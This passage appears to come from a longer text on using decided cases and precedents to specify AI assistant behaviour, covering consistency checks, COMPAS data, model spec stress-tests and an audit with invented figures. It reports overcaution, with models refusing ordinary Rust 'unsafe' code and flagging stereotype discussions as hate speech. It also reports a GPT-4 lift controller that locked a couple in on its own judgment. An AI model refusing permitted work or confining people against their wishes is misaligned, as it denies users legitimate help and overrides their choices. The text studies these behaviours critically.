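Soons and Feelders first tried the methods on artificial cases described by two graded facts with 50 values each. A program generated order-respecting outcomes at random and hid them, and each method had to settle a pool of 833 cases by asking for outcomes one at a time. A third method asked about undecided cases at random but drew the same a fortiori conclusions from the answers. These are the average numbers of questions over 100 trials:

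| Share of the pool settled | Best worst case | Binary search | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| 80% | 12 | 14 | 27 |
| 100% | 67 | 56 | 95 |

Twelve well-chosen questions settled four fifths of the pool, but settling the rest took another 55. Soons and Feelders suggest that the undecided cases eventually split into small groups that the order doesn't connect, so each new answer settles very little. Designers who can tolerate a few open cases may therefore want to stop early.

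The results on real data depend heavily on the share of pairs of cases that the order can rank, which the researchers call *comparability*. The table covers the three datasets with two possible outcomes, with two thirds of the cases in the pool each time.

| Dataset | Cases in total | Comparability | Questions to settle 80% of the pool | The same, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohsumed (relevance of search results) | 156 | 66% | 3.2 | 6.3 |
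| Haberman (survival after surgery) | 306 | 33% | 20 | 25.3 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 768 | 7% | 256 | 222 |

In the Pima data, careful selection led at first but then did worse than random selection, and both methods needed answers for more than 40 per cent of the pool. Careful selection may also do poorly with a long list of factors, because the order then ranks few pairs. If every description is equally likely, it ranks about 33 per cent of pairs with six factors but only about 0.1 per cent with 26. Real questions cluster, so the true figure may be higher, but designers should measure it before they rely on careful selection.

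These experiments also assume that the person who answers never contradicts the order. Real outcomes did contradict it, so Soons and Feelders changed some of the outcomes before running them, including 53 of the 768 in the Pima data. A team that decides hard cases over several months will probably contradict itself too.

Tao (2025), in *Monotone Classification with Relative Approximations*, asks how many outcomes a program must look up to find a good order-respecting classification when even the best one gets some cases wrong. Any method that finds the best one more than two thirds of the time must look up a number of outcomes proportional to the size of the pool, even if the cases differ on only one graded fact.

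A small tolerance makes the task much cheaper. Suppose the best classification makes 100 mistakes and the designers will accept 110, a margin of ε = 0.1. The number of questions then grows roughly as

w / ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors, and Tao proves that no method can do much better. Here w is the *width* of the pool, meaning the largest number of cases of which the order ranks no two. The width is 1 if people differ only in age. For the 64 dose situations it is 20, the number with exactly three favourable facts. Halving the margin makes the task about four times as expensive. Tao's motivating application is matching product listings from different shops, where a person has to check each pair by hand.

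### Two people who contradict thousands

A single unusual case can conflict with many others, as the COMPAS data show. The data record whether police booked each defendant into jail for a new offence within two years. Only 8.1 per cent of the 5,873 cases are consistent, and van Woerkom traces much of the conflict to two of the 88 landmarks.

| | Did not reoffend | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 23 | 49 |
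| Sex | male | female |
| Charge | felony | misdemeanour |
| Days in jail | 70 | 0 |
| Days in custody | 70 | 0 |
| Earlier offences | 11 | 0 |
| People whose outcome the case forces | 4,036 | 4,969 |
| Of these, people with the opposite outcome | 1,765 | 2,296 |

(The woman's total may be a misprint for 4,996, since the published figures for the people who did and didn't reoffend add up to that.)

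In this model, youth, male sex, a more serious charge, more time in jail or custody and more earlier offences all point towards reoffending. The young man looks likelier to reoffend than the woman on every one of these, yet she reoffended and he did not. If both cases were precedents, the model would have to predict that anyone who looked less risky than he did would not reoffend, and that anyone who looked riskier than she did would.

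His case contradicts 59 per cent of the people who reoffended, and hers contradicts 80 per cent of those who did not. Together they account for 4,061 of the 5,400 inconsistent cases. Deleting both might not help much, because other landmarks may contradict many of the same people.

Both records may be correct. Someone with an 80 per cent chance of reoffending still has a 20 per cent chance of not doing so, and in a large enough group some such people will stay out of jail. As van Woerkom points out, when an elderly woman with no criminal record commits an offence, nobody else has to do the same. Nobody decided that the reasons for reoffending outweighed the reasons against it, so later cases have no earlier decision to respect.

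A judgment of risk is different because the official making it has weighed the facts. An official who rates the 49-year-old woman as high risk and then a younger man with ten earlier offences as low risk should explain why. This suggests that risk ratings should be much more consistent than reoffending. The relabelled data were fully consistent, but a simple rule supplied every outcome, and a fixed rule of that kind could hardly produce inconsistent ones.

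van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, ran a harder test on the risk scores that COMPAS itself had produced, using records for 11,671 assessments. The recorded facts were the person's sex, partnership status, number of earlier offences, age, and age at first arrest. Depending on the type of score and how the researchers ordered the facts, only 0 to 14 per cent of the scores were consistent.

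The researchers attribute this to missing facts. According to its developers, COMPAS largely adds up weighted facts, which should make its scores consistent with a fortiori reasoning. But it also uses facts missing from the published data, such as drug problems and education. So someone with more earlier offences can receive a lower score for a good reason that the data don't show. This explanation is plausible, but nobody can confirm it without those facts.

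The program's recommended level of supervision gives some support to the explanation, because its main inputs are risk scores that the data do include. Here consistency reached 100 per cent when the researchers used scores on a ten-point scale and ordered them by hand. With the unconverted scores it was 84 per cent, and with "low", "medium" and "high" labels 72 per cent. But when linear regression chose the order, it fell to 22 per cent for the ten-point scores and to zero for the labels. Judgments can obey precedent, then, but a case base will show this only if it records the facts that the judge used and orders them correctly. (The same analysis also uncovered an error in how the published data converted the original scores to the ten-point scale.)

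### Limiting the damage

Suppose the designers want the assistant to answer clinicians unless there are signs of self-harm, but one of them answers the question with A1 against W1, W2 and W3 by mistake. This forces the wrong outcome in all 16 situations with both A1 and W1. Mistakenly refusing the same question would have forced declining in only two situations. The cases that settle the most also tend to be hard ones, where people are most likely to err, which raises the risk further.

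A designer can catch some mistakes by checking what a decision would force before adopting it. In this example, a program could list the 28 newly settled situations and show her a few. One involves the clinician who shows signs of self-harm while asking about a harmless medicine. If the designer would decline that question, she can't consistently answer the harder one, and she should reconsider. The list may also reveal a fault in the factors, such as a fact that favors answering in some combinations and declining in others.

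Under the reason model, a narrow stated reason also limits the damage from a wrong example. Suppose the designers answer a question with A1, A2 and A3 against W1. If they give only A1 as their reason, the precedent forces answering in eight situations. If they name all three factors, it forces answering in two. They can start with the narrow reason and add a broader precedent later, whereas narrowing a reason means reinterpreting an old decision. This protection is missing where designers need it most, in the case with A1 against all three W factors. A1 is the only reason available there, so the precedent settles 32 situations however they word it.

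Several people could decide the hard cases independently. If each of three judges is wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If the designers adopt a precedent only when all three agree, they adopt a wrong outcome 0.1 per cent of the time and leave 27 per cent of the cases undecided. These error rates are optimistic, since people with the same training may well misjudge a hard case in the same way. It makes sense to use several judges for decisions that would settle many situations, and one judge for those that would settle two or three.

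Even with these precautions, the selection procedure can't reveal mistakes, because it selects only undecided situations, where either outcome is consistent with the case base. The case base will therefore stay consistent however many mistakes the team makes. To find mistakes, the designers must also decide some cases that their precedents already settle, without looking at the forced outcome first.

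Such checks most easily detect the mistakes that spread furthest, because wherever a wrong precedent forces the wrong outcome, a correct decision would contradict it. Even if the designers decided the other 63 situations correctly, a mistake about a borderline case under the balanced rule would contradict none of those decisions, but it would affect only that one situation.

Which questions the designers check still matters. With the frequencies assumed earlier for the hospital, only 1.6 per cent of questions come from clinicians who show signs of self-harm. A random check of 100 questions would have about a one in five chance of including none of these, and so of missing the careless precedent. If the designers instead checked three questions that showed signs of self-harm, they would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one from a clinician.

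Once a check reveals a conflict, somebody has to decide which case to correct. Duivesteijn and Feelders, in *Nearest Neighbour Classification with Monotonicity Constraints*, repair training data automatically by changing as few outcomes as possible. If the careless precedent conflicts with three later decisions that don't conflict with one another, this method changes the careless one. If it conflicts with only one later decision, changing either case restores consistency, and the count gives no reason to prefer the correct one. If several people have made the same mistake, the method can also change the one case they got right. The designers can more safely use the smallest repair as a list of cases to re-examine.

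## Example sets for AI systems

The dose assistant has six agreed facts and only two possible outcomes, so anyone can work out what its precedents settle. Developers of general-purpose assistants may have thousands of examples, but they rarely have an agreed list of facts or a short list of outcomes. Without these, they can't compute which replies their examples force. Some researchers have tried to find the cases left open indirectly, by looking for questions to which AI models give different answers.

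### Case repositories

An early proposal for guiding AI systems by decided cases came from Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*. They wanted to supplement broad principles, such as being helpful and harmless, with judgments about particular questions. Their method has four stages, which they illustrate with legal advice:

1. The researchers collected 33 questions that people might ask an AI system, many of them from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks for a legal strategy.
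2. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of reply would be appropriate and which facts this depended on. For the game company, these included where it operates, what data it collects and whether children play its games.
3. A language model, GPT-4, wrote variants of a question by changing one of these facts. In three variants of the game company's question, its advertisers collect no data, collect data for themselves, or share what they collect with the company.
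4. Members of the public rate five kinds of reply to each question, from a content warning to a detailed answer. They judge how appropriate and how harmful each would be, and they can also correct the question.

The paper reports no ratings from the last stage, so it describes how to build a case base but doesn't supply one.

The workshops produce something like a list of factors, but they don't establish which way each one counts. If children play the company's games, this could favour a cautious reply, because the legal risks are greater, or a detailed one, because the owner needs to know about those risks. The variants could help settle this. If two questions differ only in whether children play, and people want a more cautious reply to one than to the other, the comparison shows which way the fact counts for that pair. It may still count the other way in another question, as rain did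 for the jogger.

People may also rate both a general answer and a follow-up question as appropriate. Such ratings come close to a strong permission to give either, which a precedent can't express.

Feng and colleagues were still looking for a way to tell when they had enough cases. Traffic coverage is one candidate, but to compute it they would need a direction for each fact and a rule for turning ratings into outcomes.

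Two members of the group, Chen and Zhang, also wrote *Case Law Grounding*, which relies on judgments of similarity and so doesn't need fixed directions. By 2026, Caputo was treating case-based reasoning as a separate technique, alongside training on human feedback and on written principles. Other researchers have since used generated cases to test written rules rather than replace them.

### Worked examples in published documents

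OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public document on how its models should behave, contains both rules and worked examples. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) discusses an example from the April 2025 edition. A user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without raising moral concerns.

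Zhang and colleagues asked five OpenAI models for an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, and all five refused. The researchers call the tobacco example directly analogous and conclude that the refusals contradict the document.

The a fortiori test doesn't support that conclusion. A business plan for a legal product need not contain anything false, but the essay would have to defend a claim that the medical evidence contradicts. If the list of factors includes falsehood as a reason for refusing, the essay request has an opposing factor that the tobacco request lacked, so the tobacco example doesn't force the model to write the essay. Zhang and colleagues are arguing from resemblance, as in Roth's first dismissal case, and someone has to decide which resemblances matter.

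They also cite two of the document's rules, that no topic is off limits and that the model should present any point on a spectrum of opinion. These rules might settle the case even though the example doesn't. They add that vaccine safety has become politically contested, but a political dispute about a claim doesn't improve the evidence for it.

Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its model Claude consists mainly of principles, which resemble the rules that courts announce more than the cases they decide. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) explains that each principle helps a model choose between two replies, for example by preferring the one that most supports freedom and equality. The paper also points out that courts can use records of lawmakers' deliberations to interpret an unclear statute, but that training on principles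 like these has no comparable record.

Like a precedent in the reason model, a worked example can settle more cases if it includes the reason for the reply. If the reason for writing the tobacco plan was that the business is legal, the example would apply to many other lawful businesses. If the reason was instead that adults may make their own choices about risk, the example would not obviously apply to a company selling to children.

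### What the forced-or-permitted test needs

The test requires an agreed list of facts, a direction for each fact and a small set of outcomes. Decisions about web shops or fitness to drive come close to supplying all three, but conversations with a general-purpose assistant usually don't.

A user can write anything, so no list covers every fact that might matter. This makes it much harder to control the earlier problems with omitted factors and with factors that people add to avoid a precedent.

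Directions are also hard to fix. A user's statement that a request is for research seems to favour answering, but people with bad intentions can say the same. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAI's instruction to assume good intentions often conflicted with its safety restrictions. A stated research purpose may favour answering when the information is fairly harmless, but count for little or even arouse suspicion when the information is dangerous.

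Outcomes cause a different problem, because "answer" and "decline" each cover many replies. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a user in a dangerous area asks how to build tools for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect himself. The study's judges found all the replies compliant. The document seems to have settled whether to give the instructions but not whether to offer other help.

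One remedy is to split the choice of reply into several yes-or-no questions, such as whether to give instructions, suggest alternatives or recommend professional help. Developers can keep precedents for each question, much as Bench-Capon does for legal issues. But the answers may depend on each other. For example, a warning may be necessary only if the reply contains instructions. Qualities such as tone and emphasis are even harder to turn into opposing outcomes.

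People may disagree about which outcome a reply represents. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied a broad curriculum that left them out. In Zhang and colleagues' study, one AI judge accepted the reply because it contained nothing false, while another rejected it because omitting established science made it inaccurate. A precedent that forces "give an accurate reply" doesn't settle the case until someone decides whether an omission can make a reply inaccurate.

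The test is therefore more practical for a narrow class of requests than for a whole assistant. For example, developers could use it for questions about medicine doses and use other methods for creative writing.

### A trained model answers anyway

A trained assistant still replies in the 56 situations that the dose precedents leave undecided. It may give the same reply every time, with no sign of uncertainty.

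Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, is one way to produce such replies. As He and colleagues describe it, a model drafts a reply, criticises it using a randomly chosen principle and revises it. Developers train a new model on the revised replies. They then have a model compare pairs of replies under randomly chosen principles, and use its preferences for further training.

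The model must express a preference even when the principle doesn't determine one, and that preference affects the training in the same way as one the principle did determine. *Mind the Gap* (2026) likewise argues that conflicting or incomplete principles leave much discretion to the people who rate replies and to the training algorithm. After thousands of such choices, a model may reply very consistently to questions that neither the principles nor the examples settle.

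He and colleagues give an example of a model acting on a question its rules didn't settle. They told GPT-4 that it controlled a lift and had to follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, apparently unaware of the danger. The model locked them in the lift. When the researchers told it that time had passed, it let them out because further confinement might do more harm. In both decisions the model weighed infection against confinement, though the laws give no rule for doing so.

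A developer could find out whether an example influenced a reply by retraining the model without that example. But an example can influence a reply without forcing it. Precedent 1 might make the assistant more willing to answer clinicians in general, including the one who shows signs of self-harm. Removing it could then change the assistant's reply to her, even though Precedent 1 doesn't force that reply.

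### Disagreement between models

If several models follow the same document and still reply differently, the document may not settle the question. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had AI models write requests in which the two values in each pair conflict. They also made versions in which the user leans strongly towards one value. In one request, an employee who is about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve costs.

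Twelve models from four companies replied to the requests. Another model scored how far each reply favoured each value in the pair, from 0 for strong opposition to 6 for strong support. For each request, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each value and used the larger of the two as the measure of disagreement. More than 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios produced wide disagreement across most models.

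The researchers then gave OpenAI's document to three AI judges and asked whether replies from the five OpenAI models complied with it. They counted a reply as flagged if most judges found it non-compliant or couldn't tell. Here are the results for three samples of 1,000 scenarios, with the middle row calculated from the other two:

| Replies flagged, out of five | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
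|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| One to four | 22.8% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
| All five | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the last row. If five different replies all fail, the document may contain a contradiction that rules out every reply. All five failed 4.6 times as often in scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed as in random scenarios, and about 13 times as often at the highest level of disagreement as at the lowest (9.7 against 0.7 per cent).

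The first row is more relevant to what a document leaves open. Where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly and all five replies passed, the document apparently permitted very different replies. This happened in only 17.9 per cent of the high-disagreement scenarios. In 77 per cent, some replies passed and others failed, which suggests that the document constrained the reply and some models did not comply. On these figures, disagreement is more often a sign of non-compliance than of a gap in the document.

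Disagreement among the judges makes this conclusion less secure. Each pair agreed on between 68 and 77 per cent of replies, but judges flagging replies at random at the same rates would have agreed on slightly more than half. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to different readings of the document rather than to oversights. Some scenarios in the middle row may therefore also be open to interpretation.

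He and colleagues measured disagreement about single rules. They turned 56 principles from Claude's 2023 constitution into requirements, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". Five open-source models then judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied. At least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the 56 rules, and in more than 85 per cent for two of them, one about equal treatment and the other about desiring only humanity's benefit.

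These figures may be less bad than they sound, because a single dissent breaks unanimity. If each judge independently made mistakes about a perfectly clear rule 13 per cent of the time, all five would agree in only about 50 per cent of conversations (0.87⁵). For mistakes alone to explain the 85 per cent figure, each judge would have to be wrong about a third of the time. Ambiguity is therefore a more plausible explanation for the two worst rules than for the others.

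For a finer measure, He and colleagues use *entropy*, which is

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where p(y) is the share of judges who reach verdict y. Entropy is 0 when five judges agree, about 0.72 when they split four to one, and about 0.97 when they split three to two. The researchers used it to test two remedies. Telling all the judges to read rules in the same way, for example broadly or narrowly, usually reduced disagreement, though the best instruction varied from rule to rule. Rewriting the rules helped too. For five rules, average entropy fell from between 0.27 and 0.41 to below 0.1, this time measured with one model that judged each reply under 12 different ways of reading a rule.

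But a rewritten rule can be clearer because it requires less. One original rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery. The new version only forbids replies to promote or condone them. A reply about cake recipes obviously satisfies the new rule, but a strict reader might say it fails the old one. He and colleagues asked seven people to check for changes of meaning, but acknowledge that agreement between judges doesn't guarantee that a rule does what its authors intended.

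### Later measures

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, ask people, or AI models playing different people, to apply a policy to a set of cases. Each rater answers two questions about a case: does the policy permit it, and does the policy prohibit it? A rater scores 1 for permitted and not prohibited, 0 for prohibited and not permitted, and ½ for neither. If x̄ is the average score, the disagreement about the case is

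4x̄(1 − x̄).

This is 0 if everyone agrees on whether the policy permits or prohibits the case, and reaches its maximum of 1 when the average is ½.

The two questions are useful because a policy may neither prohibit nor permit an action. Dong and colleagues consider a classroom rule that students may not use AI for their homework. The rule doesn't prohibit a student from quizzing herself with AI, but it doesn't explicitly permit this either. In the terms used earlier, her use is weakly but not strongly permitted. If every rater answers no to both questions, the average is ½ and the case gets the maximum score, even though the raters agree completely. A case gets the same score if half the raters consider it permitted and half consider it prohibited. The researchers therefore also split the score into uncertainty within raters and differences between them. The homework case has only the first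 kind.

Dong and colleagues tested simulated raters against real ones by writing 20 university speech policies and applying them to 20 real campus controversies. Thirty Americans, balanced by political party, rated each policy. The simulated scores ranked the policies in a moderately similar order to the human ratings, with a correlation of 0.48. Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy was worked much less well. The test covers only one subject and 20 policies, and the researchers warn that scores from different sets of cases or raters are not comparable.

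They also cite two studies from 2026. Clifford and colleagues reconstructed written principles from people's preferences and found that different systems applying the same principles agreed only 73 per cent of the time. Hall and Paschal had AI models score how clearly contracts on prediction markets were worded. A contract that later led to a dispute would score as less clear than one that didn't about three times in four. This is stronger evidence than agreement with other raters, because people had money at stake in these disputes.

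Detailed definitions reduce disagreement but don't seem to eliminate it. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared how three leading models labelled harmful conversations under a detailed set of definitions. The models still disagreed 191 times. More than 30 of these disagreements concerned role-play directed at real people, and more than 20 came from a conflict between rules about slurs and exceptions for education. A developer can use each group to identify a definition that needs another example.

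### When disagreement misleads

The earlier unanimity proof showed that an outcome is forced exactly when every order-respecting classification that fits the precedents assigns it. A panel of trained models may differ from a random sample of those classifications. Some of the models may not fit the precedents or respect the order, and those that do may resemble each other far more than randomly chosen classifications would.

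To show that a case is open, a dissenting model must respect the order and get all the precedents right. Otherwise, its dissent may just be a mistake. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* gives clear evidence of such mistakes. In 93 per cent of the disagreements between a small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, and the much larger Opus 4.6, the small model was the one that flagged the content. It reacted to harmful keywords and ignored the exceptions that followed them, for example by treating discussions of stereotypes as hate speech. Larger models can make similar mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that some of them refused to write Rust code with "unsafe" types, which are an ordinary feature of that programming language.

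Developers can remove some of this noise by first testing each model on the curated examples and dropping any model that fails. They can also ask each question several times, so that they don't mistake one model's random variation for a difference between models.

Agreement is harder to interpret. All five OpenAI models refused to write the vaccine essay, but the tobacco example doesn't force either response. He and colleagues studied broad and narrow readings more systematically. They selected conversations in which a narrow reading of a rule led a model to one verdict and a broad reading to the opposite one, then looked at the verdict the model gave without instructions. All five models leaned towards the broad reading overall, and for some rules it dominated completely. The models can therefore agree about a case even though the wording allows a different result.

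Similar training data could explain this shared habit, though the study doesn't test that. Adding a sixth model with the same habit would make the agreement look stronger without making the rule any clearer. It is more informative to ask the models to argue for both readings, or to include people likely to disagree with them.

### Can language models reason from precedents?

If a language model could apply precedents reliably, developers could use it to check which replies their examples force. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested six models on trade secrets cases built from CATO's factors. Each model received a precedent and a new case with four factors apiece, and completed three tasks with 253 examples of each:

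| Task | Models that reason before answering | One model without such reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| List every distinction | 100% | 100% |
| Say how each side could use one distinction | 65% to 92% | 30% |
| Find all the significant distinctions | 11% to 34% | 0% |

The first task is almost the same as the a fortiori test. The researchers define a distinction as either a factor for the precedent's winner that is missing from the new case, or a factor for the loser that is in the new case but not the precedent. Under the result model, a precedent forces its outcome exactly when there are no distinctions. So when the factors and their directions were already listed, all six AI models could make the comparison the result model requires, at least in short cases.

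The other tasks involve broader concerns. Suppose the plaintiff in a precedent locked a recipe away and the new plaintiff did not. The new plaintiff can play down this distinction if his employees signed confidentiality agreements, because both measures help to protect a secret. A distinction is significant if one side can emphasise it and the other can't play it down in this way.

Strict scoring doesn't fully explain the low scores on the third task, in which a model must find exactly the right set of distinctions. GPT-5 was right about single distinctions 92 per cent of the time. If its errors were independent, it should have got the whole set right about half the time even with eight distinctions, the most that two four-factor cases can have. No model got above 34 per cent. The tests used models from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

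*Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) gave language models prose descriptions of credit card applications instead of lists of factors. The models had to predict the result of a fixed procedure that starts from a default outcome and lets more specific earlier cases override it. Unlike the result model, this procedure always produces an outcome and ignores which side a factor favours.

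In one version, the language model received all the cases in a single prompt. In the other, it only identified the relevant earlier cases and their factors, and a program worked out the outcome. With GPT-4o and a new case containing all ten possible factors, the version with the program was right at least 96 per cent of the time. The single-prompt version was right between 18 and 80 per cent of the time, depending on the default and the instructions. The researchers conclude that using a program becomes more important as cases get more complicated.

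The results also fit a simpler explanation. An earlier case is relevant only if the new case has all its factors. When the new case has all ten factors, every earlier case is relevant, so the language model cannot include too many. When it has six, only about 6 per cent are relevant. In that setting the models included far too many, and the divided method did worse than the single prompt. The models seem to have trouble recognising the facts and relevant cases, rather than computing an outcome from them. Even when an earlier case was relevant, they extracted its factors correctly only about 80 per cent of the time.

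Both studies suggest having a program compare the factors while people check the facts. Neither tested whether the models could recognise when the precedents leave a case undecided, which is the judgment a developer most needs here.

### An audit with invented numbers

Developers who can agree on facts, directions and outcomes for some class of requests can compute the gaps instead of inferring them from disagreement, and then see what the assistant does there. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how this might work for the dose assistant in the hospital, using the two original precedents and the result model.

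The designers first write down the six factors, the side each one favours and what counts as answering. For example, they decide that a reply containing the figure counts as answering even if it adds a warning. They do this before reading any replies, because otherwise they might adjust the definitions to excuse the assistant.

Next, they take a random sample of 1,000 questions and record which factors are present. A language model makes a first attempt and two people correct it. The model recorded the self-harm factor correctly in 994 questions, but it missed six of the 20 that show signs of self-harm. All six otherwise meet the conditions of Precedent 1. Without the correction, the audit would have treated answering them as forced and counted six possibly dangerous answers in the assistant's favour.

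A short program then compares each question with the precedents. Precedent 1 forces answering in 670 questions, or 67 per cent, with a sampling margin of about 3 points. The other 330 are undecided. If the designers had chosen the reason model, the forced share would have been 74.5 per cent, because Precedent 1 would also have settled 75 questions from clinicians about figures that aren't in the leaflet. They should choose the model before the audit too, since the choice determines which replies count as violations.

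The assistant answers 650 of the 670 forced questions and declines 20, so it complies 97 per cent of the time. The designers read the 20 refusals and find that 12 concern doses for children, a fact that isn't on their list. They could treat these refusals as mistakes, or they could add a factor for children that favours declining. If they added the factor, Precedent 1 would no longer settle any question about a child, because it did not involve one.

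Suppose 90 of the 670 questions are of this kind. Adding the factor would reduce the forced share to 58 per cent and raise compliance to 98.6 per cent without any change in the assistant. The designers should add the factor only if they would have wanted it anyway, and they should report the results under both lists.

Precedent 2 needs a separate test because it forces the assistant to decline only about one hospital question in 5,000, and the sample contains no such questions. The designers write 50, and the assistant declines 46. The compliance rate is 92 per cent, but with so few questions the true rate could plausibly be between 81 and 97 per cent. The four wrong answers may matter more than the 20 wrong refusals, because each wrong answer gives someone who shows signs of self-harm a figure for a dangerous medicine.

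Neither reply to an undecided question contradicts a precedent, so the designers measure how much the assistant's replies vary instead of whether they comply. They ask the assistant each question in five wordings that leave the recorded facts unchanged.

| Undecided questions | Number | Always answered | Always declined | Varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of self-harm | 20 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Wants to get round a limit, no signs of self-harm | 49 | 4 | 37 | 8 |
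| Neither of these, and not a clinician | 186 | 151 | 10 | 25 |
| Neither of these, a clinician, figure not in the leaflet | 75 | 70 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **330** | **228** | **56** | **46** |

They also try five wordings of each forced question, and the assistant's reply varies in 27 of the 670, or 4 per cent, compared with 14 per cent of the undecided questions. The 4 per cent is a baseline for variation that gaps in the precedents don't cause.

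The assistant gives a steady reply to 284 of the 330 questions that the two precedents leave undecided. Someone who looked for gaps only where replies vary would find 46 of the 330. The steady replies may be good, but they come from something other than the two precedents as the result model applies them, and the next round of training could change them without contradicting either one.

The designers can now decide what to do about each group. If they are happy for the assistant to answer clinicians whose figures aren't in the leaflet, they can record a precedent that requires it. The questions with signs of self-harm are more urgent, even though there are only 20, because the stakes are high and the reply depends on the wording in eight of them. The designers could start by deciding the clinician's question with A1 and W1. After they train the assistant on that decision, they should repeat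 the audit on new questions, because the training may also change its replies to questions the new precedent doesn't settle.
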